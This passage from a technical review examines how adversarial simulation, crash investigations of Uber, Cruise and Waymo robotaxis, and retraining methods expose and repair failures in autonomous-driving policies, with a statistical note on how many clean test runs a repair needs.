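|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
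| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The policies performed slightly worse on artificial video, but the difference was far too small to explain the increase in collisions in the last column, so the traffic must have caused most of it.

Xu and colleagues then examined some failures of UniAD and SparseDrive, which both forecast where other vehicles will go. They found two common kinds. In the first, the forecast was wrong, as when UniAD did not predict that a vehicle would cut in, or SparseDrive did not predict a U-turn. In the second, the forecast was reasonably accurate but the plan was still unsafe. For example, SparseDrive planned to turn left while predicting that a vehicle would overtake on the left. UniAD planned a path into a vehicle on its right while another was overtaking on its left.

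The distinction matters for repairs because better forecasts would not help a planner that doesn't use them. The unsafe plans also fit Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' finding that UniAD's planning stage makes little use of the earlier stages' output. But Xu and colleagues reviewed only some of the failures by hand and gave no counts, so their study doesn't show which kind is more common.

The same finding makes the wrong forecasts harder to interpret, because if the planner mostly ignores forecasts, a wrong one may accompany a crash without causing it. An auditor could replace the wrong forecast with a correct one inside the network, much as Jeon and colleagues did with their probes, and see whether the plan became safe. If the plan stayed unsafe, engineers would have to repair the planner as well.

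The tests were also open-loop, so they cannot show whether UniAD would have braked in time once the other vehicle began to cut in.

### How realistic is the traffic?

A fair objection is that some adversaries drive in ways no real vehicle could. Xiao and colleagues compared CARS with three other ways of generating crashes and measured how often the attacking vehicle accelerated, jerked or cornered beyond physical limits.

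| Method | Crashes the reference driver avoids | Time spent beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

SafeSim's rate is based on only about 29 crashes, and Bezier-CAT is the researchers' own simple imitation of an earlier method. Even so, the objection is clearly sound for some methods, and readers can't judge it from a study that reports only a crash rate.

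Physically possible behaviour can still be unlikely. For example, a vehicle could smoothly keep closing in on the car until they collide, but few drivers would do this. Corso and Kochenderfer address this by including probability in the score, but their probabilities are assumptions. In the left-turn experiments, they gave each unexpected use of the indicator a probability of one in a thousand per time step, without measuring how often real drivers signal wrongly. With different figures, the search might have selected a different rule.

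How realistic an attack has to be depends on what the auditor wants to learn. An auditor estimating how often a car will crash needs traffic that closely matches real traffic. A single odd encounter can be enough to find out whether a policy relies on turn signals, provided that the auditor repeats it with only the signal changed.

### How much of the pattern comes from the attacker?

A pattern in the attacks may reflect the attacker's limits more than the policy's. Liu and colleagues penalize their attackers for changing lanes, so the attacks will seldom show how a policy copes with a sudden cut-in. Challenger rewards its aggressive vehicle for getting close to the car being tested, so it is bound to produce many cut-ins and close passes. CARS uses one attacker at a time, so it cannot find a weakness that takes two vehicles to expose.

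The number of attackers alone can change the result. On the motorway, one attacker caused a crash in 13.6% of runs against the reinforcement-learning policy that later tried to overtake through the gap, while three attackers did so in 58.2%. Against another policy, on a road with merging traffic, a single attacker never caused a crash, but three attackers did in 4.2% of runs. An auditor who had tested only a single attacker there would have reported no weakness, so a failed attack may mean that the attacker was too weak rather than that the policy is safe.

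Comparing several policies helps separate the two influences. Xu and colleagues selected Challenger scenes in which one policy had crashed and found that the other policies also failed in a substantial share of them. The policies may share a weakness, perhaps because they learned from the same recordings, or the scenes may be difficult for any driver. Running a competent reference driver through the scenes, as CARS does, would help distinguish these explanations.

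### Explanations that come after the crash

People can usually find an explanation that fits a crash they have already seen. In one Challenger scene, a vehicle in the right-hand lane was about to overtake, but UniAD predicted that it would turn right. Xu and colleagues suggest that vehicles in right-hand lanes usually turned right in the training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it by counting such vehicles or retraining the policy with more varied examples. Boloor and colleagues also did not test their explanation that the painted lines acted as a false kerb.

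An explanation is more credible if it correctly predicts crashes that nobody has seen yet. Corso and Kochenderfer's rules partly meet this standard, because the researchers generated new traffic from each rule and counted how often the car crashed. But the new traffic came from the same starting positions as the search. If the car relies on turn signals, a false signal should also cause it to crash at other junctions, at other speeds and with a different vehicle approaching. The car should also be safe in matching encounters where the signal is correct. A rule that passed both tests would describe the car's behavior beyond the scene in which the rule was found.

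There is little evidence on whether readable attacks help auditors. Corso and Kochenderfer name the interpretability of their rules as one of three measures of success, but they assess it through their own interpretations of the rules. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report an experiment in which engineers looked for a fault with and without the new categories. Kim and colleagues' four successful patches come closer to such evidence, but specialists diagnosed the faults by working through the failures by hand, on a planner whose code they could read.

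An experiment with planted faults, like the one that would test CW-Net's display, would also work here. Half of the engineers would receive the rules or failure types. Wrong diagnoses would need particular attention, because people may stop looking too soon once they have a neat rule. For example, an engineer who read that the car hits pedestrians who walk at a steady pace might add more of them to the training data, when the real fault was that the car braked too late for any pedestrian.

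## What have investigations of real robotaxi failures established?

Investigators of a real crash, unlike auditors working in simulation, start with what the car recorded and what its operator hands over. Official documents on Uber, Cruise and Waymo show what they have been able to establish from this evidence.

### Uber in Tempe: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.)

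Uber's system detected an object, labelled it, predicted its path, and changed the car's plan if the two paths crossed. The investigators built a timeline from the records each stage left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
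| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking withheld for one second |
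| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sound, plan to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, so the failure occurred in the processing after detection. The system predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow the lane. Each time the pedestrian's label changed, the system therefore lost the evidence that she was walking across the road.

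The design also limited emergency braking. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the system withheld braking for one second in case of a false alarm and relied on the human operator to act. If the collision was still unavoidable within the limits after that second, the system sounded a warning and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

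Under those limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and a stop from 70 km/h took about 40 metres. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, when the system predicted that the pedestrian would move along the next lane. A correct prediction then would have left enough room to stop. The system first placed her fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only about 22 metres away.

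The timeline does not show why the system mistook a person with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB attributes both the missing pedestrian label and the wrong predicted path to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. This explains the path better than the label because, according to the same report, the system could label people away from crosswalks as pedestrians and use their speed to predict that they would cross.

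Investigators also needed Uber's help. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor information, and the investigating group included one employee of Uber and one of Volvo, which had built the car. The system lost earlier positions because of a design rule, so Uber's engineers could describe the rule and later change it.

Investigators had to look beyond the system's behaviour to determine the cause of the crash. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

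Uber then changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This supports the diagnosis, but the simulation tested a whole new version, so it cannot show which change let the car brake in time.

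### Cruise in San Francisco: a front impact recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 6 metres. The following January, Cruise (2024) filed a law firm's review with a California regulator. The review came with a redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired.

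Exponent traced the second movement through several programs. After detecting an impact, the car's collision software calculated where the car had been hit from the object positions tracked just beforehand. The laser sensors had detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

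That mistake determined the next manoeuvre. A front impact would have led to an emergency stop, but this side impact led the system to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the system did not classify its position as a place to stop. The car set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping and reached 12 km/h.

The car made its final stop without having identified the woman underneath it. Her body resisted the car's motion and one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, so the system responded as it would to a malfunction. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not label or track them.

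Exponent also ruled out intermittent labelling as the explanation. The error that mattered was in the system's estimate of the pedestrian's position. Cruise's system had labelled the pedestrian only intermittently before the impact, much as Uber's had in Tempe. But its collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so a steady label would not have changed its response.

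Exponent calls the side-impact reading the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but by its own account, correcting either one would probably have kept the car still. In November 2023, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 vehicles. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, their collision software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was.

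Whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian is disputed. Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in its lane. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it.

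In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) interprets the same data more critically. The other car struck the pedestrian in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Before that first impact, Cruise's system had predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path. Koopman also objects that the Cruise car moved off again before remote staff could assess the scene.

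The argument about anticipation is the stronger part of this criticism, because braking at 0.78 seconds would have left no time to recognise the hazard. The two sides agree on the logged events but disagree about how much foresight to expect from a robotaxi. Xiao and colleagues had the same difficulty in simulation, where the share of crashes counted as avoidable depended on the reference driver they chose.

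Exponent relied on Cruise's data, documents, engineers and viewing software, and stated that it could not guarantee the source material was complete. Redactions hide much of Exponent's description of how the car perceived the scene, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

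Regulators also depended on Cruise for information. By the next morning, Cruise's leaders knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but they did not mention it in their first briefings to officials. They relied on a video to show it, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

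### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Texas, for example, prohibits this. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025 after one of the cars passed a bus with its stop arm extended. Topka, the agency's head of defect investigations, later asked Waymo about 19 documented incidents in Austin and whether it planned a recall.

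According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December for 3,067 vehicles, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed the system to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. Because of the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

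Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The explanation is specific and accounts for why the behaviour appeared with one release even though the features for priority vehicles were older. But the recall report has no second-by-second record like the one from Tempe, so outsiders cannot check whether each incident happened this way.

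At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

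Fixing the priority rule could not have corrected the worker's wrong answer. Engineers would also want to know why the car needed the worker's help, and whether one wrong answer should be enough to make it pass a bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the 2025 remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo reported finishing the update.

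Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based partly on the regulator's filing, quotes this reply and notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. A car can also pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

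A query can lead NHTSA to seek another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. For example, if there were 8 incidents in the two months before the fix and 12 in the ten months after, the rate would have fallen from 4 a month to 1.2. Measuring the real change would require the dates of the incidents and the number of times the cars encountered a stopped bus, neither of which is public.

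### What an end-to-end policy would have left in the log

Had Uber's car run a plain end-to-end policy, its log could have held the sensor data, the network's internal activity and a series of planned paths. The paths might have gone straight, then slightly to the right, then straight again at a lower speed. Investigators would have seen when the plan changed, but the log would not have recorded the pedestrian's classification changing from vehicle to bicycle.

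Object boxes and forecasts like UniAD's would not fully make up for this, because an end-to-end planner may largely ignore them. In the Tempe crash, the label was strong evidence because the system was designed so that the predicted path depended on it.

Investigators could still run experiments on the recorded scene. They could give the same policy the original sensor data, then remove the bicycle, add a crosswalk, or replace the earlier frames with copies of the latest one. If replacing the frames did not change the plan, the policy was probably not using the pedestrian's movement, a problem similar to Uber's system discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions. Like testing a written reason, these experiments would require the log, the exact version of the policy, and a way to run it.

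More of the Cruise account would probably still apply if the car had used an end-to-end policy. The car's second movement depended on a collision detector, a map and a fixed choice of responses, all of which a company could keep as separate programs around such a policy.

The modular cars were not fully interpretable either. Cruise used a deep network to predict how other road users would move. Exponent reported that the network had not predicted that the pedestrian would enter the car's lane, but the public version of its analysis does not explain how the network made its predictions.

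In the Waymo case, the named cause was a calculation that the car was blocking another vehicle. A plain log from an end-to-end policy would have shown only that the car stopped for a bus and then drove on. Engineers could have linked the behaviour to the update by running the August release and the previous one on the same recordings. They would have had to edit the scenes, for example by removing the vehicles behind the car, to find out what the new version was responding to.

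### What authorities can demand

In the United States, NHTSA does not approve driving systems before they go on the road, and its main powers apply afterwards. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes, and the agency can send formal demands for information, backed by fines. In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), NHTSA asked Cruise about its system's behaviour near pedestrians, and it sent *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) as part of its inquiry into Waymo and school buses. The NTSB can obtain evidence and recommend changes but cannot require them. After the Tempe crash, it recommended that NHTSA make developers submit safety self-assessments, as NHTSA (2020) acknowledged in its reply. Uber had published its 2018 self-assessment voluntarily.

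Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. It makes a company answerable for how an authorised car drives, lets the authorities demand safety information, makes withholding or falsifying that information an offence, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The European Union requires fully automated vehicles to be approved in advance. Manufacturers have to document the design and testing, show that they manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, record data and report safety-related events. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but not of a car's choice of path. The Act leaves vehicle approval largely to separate legislation.

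United Nations vehicle regulations apply only in countries that adopt them, and the United States does not. A broad UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for governments to vote on in 2026, centres on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. None of these regimes requires a manufacturer to prove that an explanation of a particular manoeuvre is faithful.

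The older UN rules for automated lane keeping require a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. In Tempe, such a recorder would have shown that the system was driving until the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, but it would not have stored any of the labels the system assigned to the pedestrian.

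## Do audit findings lead to repairs that hold?

When engineers at Uber and Waymo traced a failure to a specific rule, they could rewrite that rule. A learned policy has no such rule, so engineers usually have to change its training or check its plans before the car follows them.

The diagnosis should determine which repair they choose. PlanT 2.0 swerved at harmless cones because roadworks hardly varied in its training data, which calls for more varied roadworks, although nobody has yet tried this remedy. If a car crashes when other vehicles cut in, engineers can train it against traffic that cuts in. If its planned paths leave the road, a program can compare each path with a map and reject the bad ones. (Motzkus and Bernhard's suppression of harmful units is a further option, but its benefits are uncertain.)

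A repair holds if it works on cases engineers did not use to develop it, including attacks devised later, and does not make ordinary driving worse.

### From types of crash to a repaired planner

*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes E², a system that finds a planner's failures and then uses them for training. E² starts with a model of normal traffic and selects a few vehicles that are close to conflict with others. A language model helps rule out vehicles that could not plausibly interfere with the tested car, such as parked ones. E² then steers the remaining vehicles towards a crash, with a penalty for straying too far from normal traffic. An intensity setting controls how strongly it steers them.

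The researchers attacked three planners at intensity 2. The lane-graph planner follows hand-written rules, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) uses a formula to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and BITS is partly learned.

| Planner | Runs with a crash | Front impact | Side impact | Rear impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-graph | 51.43% | 11.43% | 42.86% | 28.57% | 2.11 m/s |
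| IDM | 51.43% | 25.71% | 24.71% | 25.71% | 2.23 m/s |
| BITS | 25.71% | 17.14% | 20.00% | 17.14% | 19.70 m/s |

The counts for the three kinds of impact add up to more than the total, so some runs must count under more than one kind. The first two planners had the same crash rate, but the lane-graph planner had side impacts much more often. Guo and colleagues infer that other vehicles exploited its rigid lane-keeping by cutting in. BITS crashed half as often, but at about 71 km/h instead of 8, so it may not be safer.

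These profiles may rest on little data. All but one of the percentages are multiples of 1/35, so each planner may have had as few as 35 runs, and BITS may have crashed in nine of them. The claim that rigid lane-keeping caused the side impacts is also untested. One test would be to let the planner move sideways to avoid a vehicle while keeping everything else unchanged.

The researchers repaired only the lane-graph planner, using the crashes E² had generated. They mention a search over settings, and the planner is rule-based and has no network to retrain, so they probably repaired it by finding better values for its existing rules. On the scenes used for tuning, failures fell by 100% at intensity 1 but by 42.84% at intensity 2. On separate scenes, they fell by between 30% and 37.5%.

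The repair therefore carried over at least partly to new scenes. E² also generated the attacks in those scenes, so the result does not show how the planner would handle a different kind of attacker. The percentages also don't show how many crashes there were, and a fall from eight to five would be a 37.5% reduction.

Guo and colleagues report no test in ordinary traffic. On the separate scenes, the car's average acceleration fell by 97.85% at one intensity and 130.91% at the other. If these are ordinary percentage changes, the second means the average became negative and the car was mostly slowing down. The researchers interpret this as caution in unfamiliar situations, but a planner that brakes for everything would also crash less. They do not report whether side impacts fell more than other kinds of collision, which would have helped confirm the diagnosis.

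### Attackers trained after the repair

A tougher test is to train new adversaries against the repaired policy to look for any remaining weaknesses. *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) did this for a small network that controlled the accelerator and brake to follow another vehicle on a motorway. The adversary drove the vehicle in front, with limits on its speed and braking that were meant to keep every collision avoidable.

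Kuutti and colleagues trained the policy and its adversaries at the same time. To stop the policy from forgetting how to drive normally, they penalised it for departing from what the original policy would have done:

penalty = λ × |new pedal command − original pedal command|

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the researchers tested each version of the policy against five new adversaries for 2,500 episodes each. The table shows the average number of collisions and how many seconds behind the other vehicle the car stayed in ordinary driving.

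| Training | Collisions with new adversaries | Average gap in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 800 | 1.99 s |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 0 | 21.08 s |
| One fixed adversary | 2,490 | 3.30 s |
| One adversary that keeps learning | 1,150 | 2.02 s |
| 5 adversaries that keep learning | 456 | 1.99 s |
| 25 adversaries that keep learning | 78 | 1.99 s |
| 50 adversaries that keep learning | 320 | 1.99 s |

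The version with no collisions had learned to stay an average of 585 metres behind the vehicle in front, but it would have ranked as the best repair on collisions alone. With the penalty, training against one fixed adversary taught the policy to beat that adversary but not to follow safely. The policy became far worse against new adversaries and crashed 55 times in ordinary driving.

Training against 25 adversaries cut collisions by 90.25% and left ordinary driving almost unchanged. Training against 50 gave worse results. The researchers suggest this was because the total amount of training was fixed, so the policy got less practice against each adversary.

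The test adversaries were new, but each was still a single vehicle ahead with the same limits, so the result doesn't cover cut-ins or pedestrians. They also still found collisions, although finding the first one took an average of 1,146 episodes instead of 245.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) comes closer to testing against unfamiliar attackers. Its method, ADV-0, alternates between training a driving policy and training hostile traffic, so the traffic keeps adapting to the policy's remaining weaknesses. The researchers then tested the policies against traffic from three other attack methods. The policies crashed in an average of 25.0% of these tests, compared with 33.9% for policies trained only with recorded traffic, so they are still far from repaired. Their crash rate was also lower in recorded traffic without an attacker, at 15.9%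 compared with 20.9%.

### Training against altered inputs

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes constrained adversarial training to address a different threat. The adversary slightly alters the numbers the policy receives, including the car's own speed and the positions of the six nearest vehicles, but does not change the traffic itself. It earns a reward only if the car crashes, so it can spread an attack over several steps. The task is a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic.

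Two constraints limit how far the training can distort the policy. One discourages actions that the adversary's network rates as likely to lead to a crash when the inputs are accurate. The other keeps the policy's actions similar whether the inputs are accurate or altered. The table shows the percentage of successful turns at three limits on the size of the alterations.

| Policy | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
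|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard learning method | 100.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| DARRL, an earlier defence | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| Constrained adversarial training | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

The claimed improvement of at least 27.9% is relative, and amounts to 19 percentage points at the largest limit. The claim does not hold for the smallest alterations, where the new policy did slightly worse than SAC. Without an attack, the new policy succeeded every time and averaged 12.57 metres per second, compared with SAC's 13.11, so its ordinary driving was only a little worse on this one manoeuvre.

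The new policy's success rate rose from 74.5% to 87.2% when the limit on the adversary's alterations was raised from 0.03 to 0.05. An adversary with the larger limit can still make every smaller alteration, so raising the limit cannot weaken the best possible attack. Unless the researchers trained a separate policy for each limit, the adversary must have missed more damaging attacks at 0.05, and the 87.2% overstates the policy's robustness.

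Unlike Kuutti and colleagues, Fan and colleagues do not report training a fresh adversary against the finished policy. They tested it with random alterations and another kind of calculated alteration, but measured only how much the policy's actions changed, not whether it crashed. That measure is not enough, because in their results a policy trained with TD3, another standard method, was among the steadiest under the calculated alterations yet succeeded in only about 5% of turns against the main adversary at the largest limit.

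### Rejecting plans that leave the road

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) began by counting the worst failures of the planner DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 653 of 12,146 cases, and in 448 of these its planned path left the drivable road.

During training, DriveSafer adds penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. While the car is driving, it creates variations on the planner's preferred path by changing the heading or speed by 5% or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all of these against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest.

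| NAVSIM result | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a score of zero | 653 | 340 |
| Of these, off the road | 448 | 154 |
| Of these, other causes only | 205 | 186 |
| Collision score | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Progress score | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Overall score | 88.1 | 90.3 |

The repair mainly reduced failures that a map can clearly help prevent. Off-road cases fell by 66%, but zero scores with other causes fell by only 9%. Avoiding collisions depends on predicting what other road users will do, and a map helps little with that. The planner also made more progress, so it did not reduce failures simply by driving less.

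DriveSafer's success is partly built into the test, because DriveSafer checks paths against the underlying map and NAVSIM also uses a map to decide whether a path has left the road. A real car's map can be wrong, as Cruise's was in San Francisco. Sural and Rajkumar do not separate the effect of the training penalties from that of the final check. NAVSIM is also not a closed-loop test.

A check that can reject a driving model's plan before the car carries it out needs a good alternative to that plan. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), such a check greatly reduced collisions but slightly lowered task success, because rejecting a plan without an alternative left only a cautious fallback. Sampling another action from the same planner may not provide a better one. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) reports that repeated sampling avoided few collisions because the new actions tended to resemble the unsafe one.

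### Scenes aimed at one planner

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used a diagnosis to choose which part of a network to retrain in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They ran DiffusionDrive on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with realistic images of impending collisions. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's crashes, its detector had reliably picked up the other vehicle. They concluded that the fault was in planning, so they left the perception part unchanged.

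To generate training scenes, they copied the planning part and fed it exact object positions instead of camera images. This let them quickly calculate how a change in another vehicle's movement would alter the plan. They searched for movements that led to a crash, discarded those where the car could not have avoided it, and computed a safe path for the rest. Rendering the results as video gave them 50 training scenes for each planner. The table compares these with other sets of 50 scenes by the percentage of NeuroNCAP runs that ended in a collision.

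| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Car recovers from a disturbed path | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| Aggressive traffic, aimed at neither planner | 19.1 | 38.8 |
| Aimed at the other planner | 15.7 | 30.8 |
| Aimed at this planner | 12.2 | 19.2 |

DiffusionDrive gained far more from its own scenes than from SparseDrive's. This fits the earlier finding that PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ relied on different cues at roadworks, and suggests that engineers cannot always copy a repair from one policy to another.

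The test was reasonably independent, since NeuroNCAP uses its own scenarios and produces images by a different method. Collision rates on ordinary nuScenes recordings did not rise, although SparseDrive's average distance from the recorded path grew from 0.61 to 0.67 metres. None of the training scenes contained a hostile pedestrian or cyclist, so the repair might not help the car in the van example.

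The scenes of aggressive traffic show that a repair can improve open-loop results without improving closed-loop driving. They came from the method behind Challenger, and on Challenger's own open-loop test they cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.67% to 0.63%, the best result of any set. They did not help DiffusionDrive at all in closed loop on NeuroNCAP.

Seyam and colleagues did not retrain the perception part for comparison, so their results support the diagnosis but do not confirm it. A detector can find a vehicle and still misjudge its speed.

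Training on varied scenes can also improve a policy without making it good enough. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) describes a planner with a shared module that performed badly on unfamiliar maps. The researchers retrained the module on scenes with rotated roads, bent lanes and missing lane boundaries. On one new map, its average sideways error fell from 14.3 to 6.0 metres, but the default setup's error was 4.5 metres. The retrained module beat the default on one of three new maps, but results on that map varied greatly between runs.

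### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose engineers repair the car in the van example and it then passes 50 vans without hitting a cyclist. If it still fails at a rate p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A policy that fails in 1% of runs has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 runs without a failure, so 50 clean runs are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Engineers need about 300 independent runs without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, because the chance of a clean record first drops below 5% at 299 runs. For a failure rate p, the number of clean runs needed is roughly 3/p, or about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. If exactly one run fails, showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 473 runs in total.

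Fan and colleagues evaluated each policy over 200 episodes. A perfect result in 200 independent episodes shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.

Showing that a repair has reduced a rare failure takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need about 2,300 runs before the repair and another 2,300 after it. The effect of Waymo's school-bus recall on real roads is hard to judge for the same reason.

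The runs also have to be independent and resemble the situations the claim is about. If engineers run one junction 300 times with slightly different sensor noise, they learn only about that junction. The calculation assumes that they test only one repair. If they try 20 useless repairs on a policy that fails 1% of the time, and give each its own 299 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. They need a fresh set of runs to check any repair that passes.

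### Did the repair need an explanation?

Many of these repairs needed only examples of failures, not an explanation of their causes. Kuutti and colleagues did not need to know why their policy hit the vehicle in front. *FactorDrive* (2026) also needed no explanation to raise a driving model's NAVSIM score from 88.4 to 91.0, using further training on fewer than 5,000 cases that were hard for the model. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a policy on failures supplied by people, the moments when a human driver took over. The policy succeeded in 81.48% of 594 closed-loop scenarios, compared with 73.23% without random variations on the training paths.

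DriveSafer used a coarse diagnosis of the type of failure, and Seyam and colleagues' repair used a coarse diagnosis of which part was faulty. Kim and colleagues needed to know the cause to decide which code to change in their four patches to Apollo.

A fair comparison would generate the same amount of training data from the same failures, with and without an explanation. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *CorrectAD*. Their system shows a vision-language model each failure, asks it for the cause, and uses the answer to request similar scenes from a video generator. They tested several versions of the system on UniAD, measuring open-loop collision rates on nuScenes.

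| Extra training data | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Random copies of existing scenes | 0.35% |
| Generated scenes, no analysis of causes | 0.31% |
| Scenes chosen by analysing causes, no generator | 0.29% |
| Existing scenes retrieved for their similarity to failures | 0.28% |
| Generated scenes based on the analysis | 0.19% |

The improvement in the last row could come from analysing the causes of the failures, or only from generating scenes that resemble them. Testing a version that generates similar scenes without analysing causes would help separate the two, but the table doesn't include one. Without the generator, analysing causes did no better than retrieving similar scenes, at 0.29% and 0.28%.

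Another reason for doubt is that the explanations can be unfaithful. Ma and colleagues report that their system chose the same category of cause as experts 91.85% of the time. In their example of a collision in the rain, the explanations attribute the crash to a slippery road. But the test only compares a planned path with recorded positions, so tyre grip cannot have caused the collision. The explanation may still have been useful, because it led the system to request more rainy scenes.

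*RefineDrive* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a vision-language-action model trained on its own failures. The paper reports that the model planned better when trained on corrected paths and structured diagnoses of the failures than on corrected paths alone. A control that shuffled the diagnoses among the failures would show whether their content mattered or only the extra training.

*AutoAgent0* compares two ways of repairing a single plan after its check rejects it. Telling the model the reason for the rejection worked better than giving it the same number of retries without the reason. The reason was certain to be faithful because the check itself had rejected the plan, but it explained only what was wrong with the plan, not why the model had proposed it.

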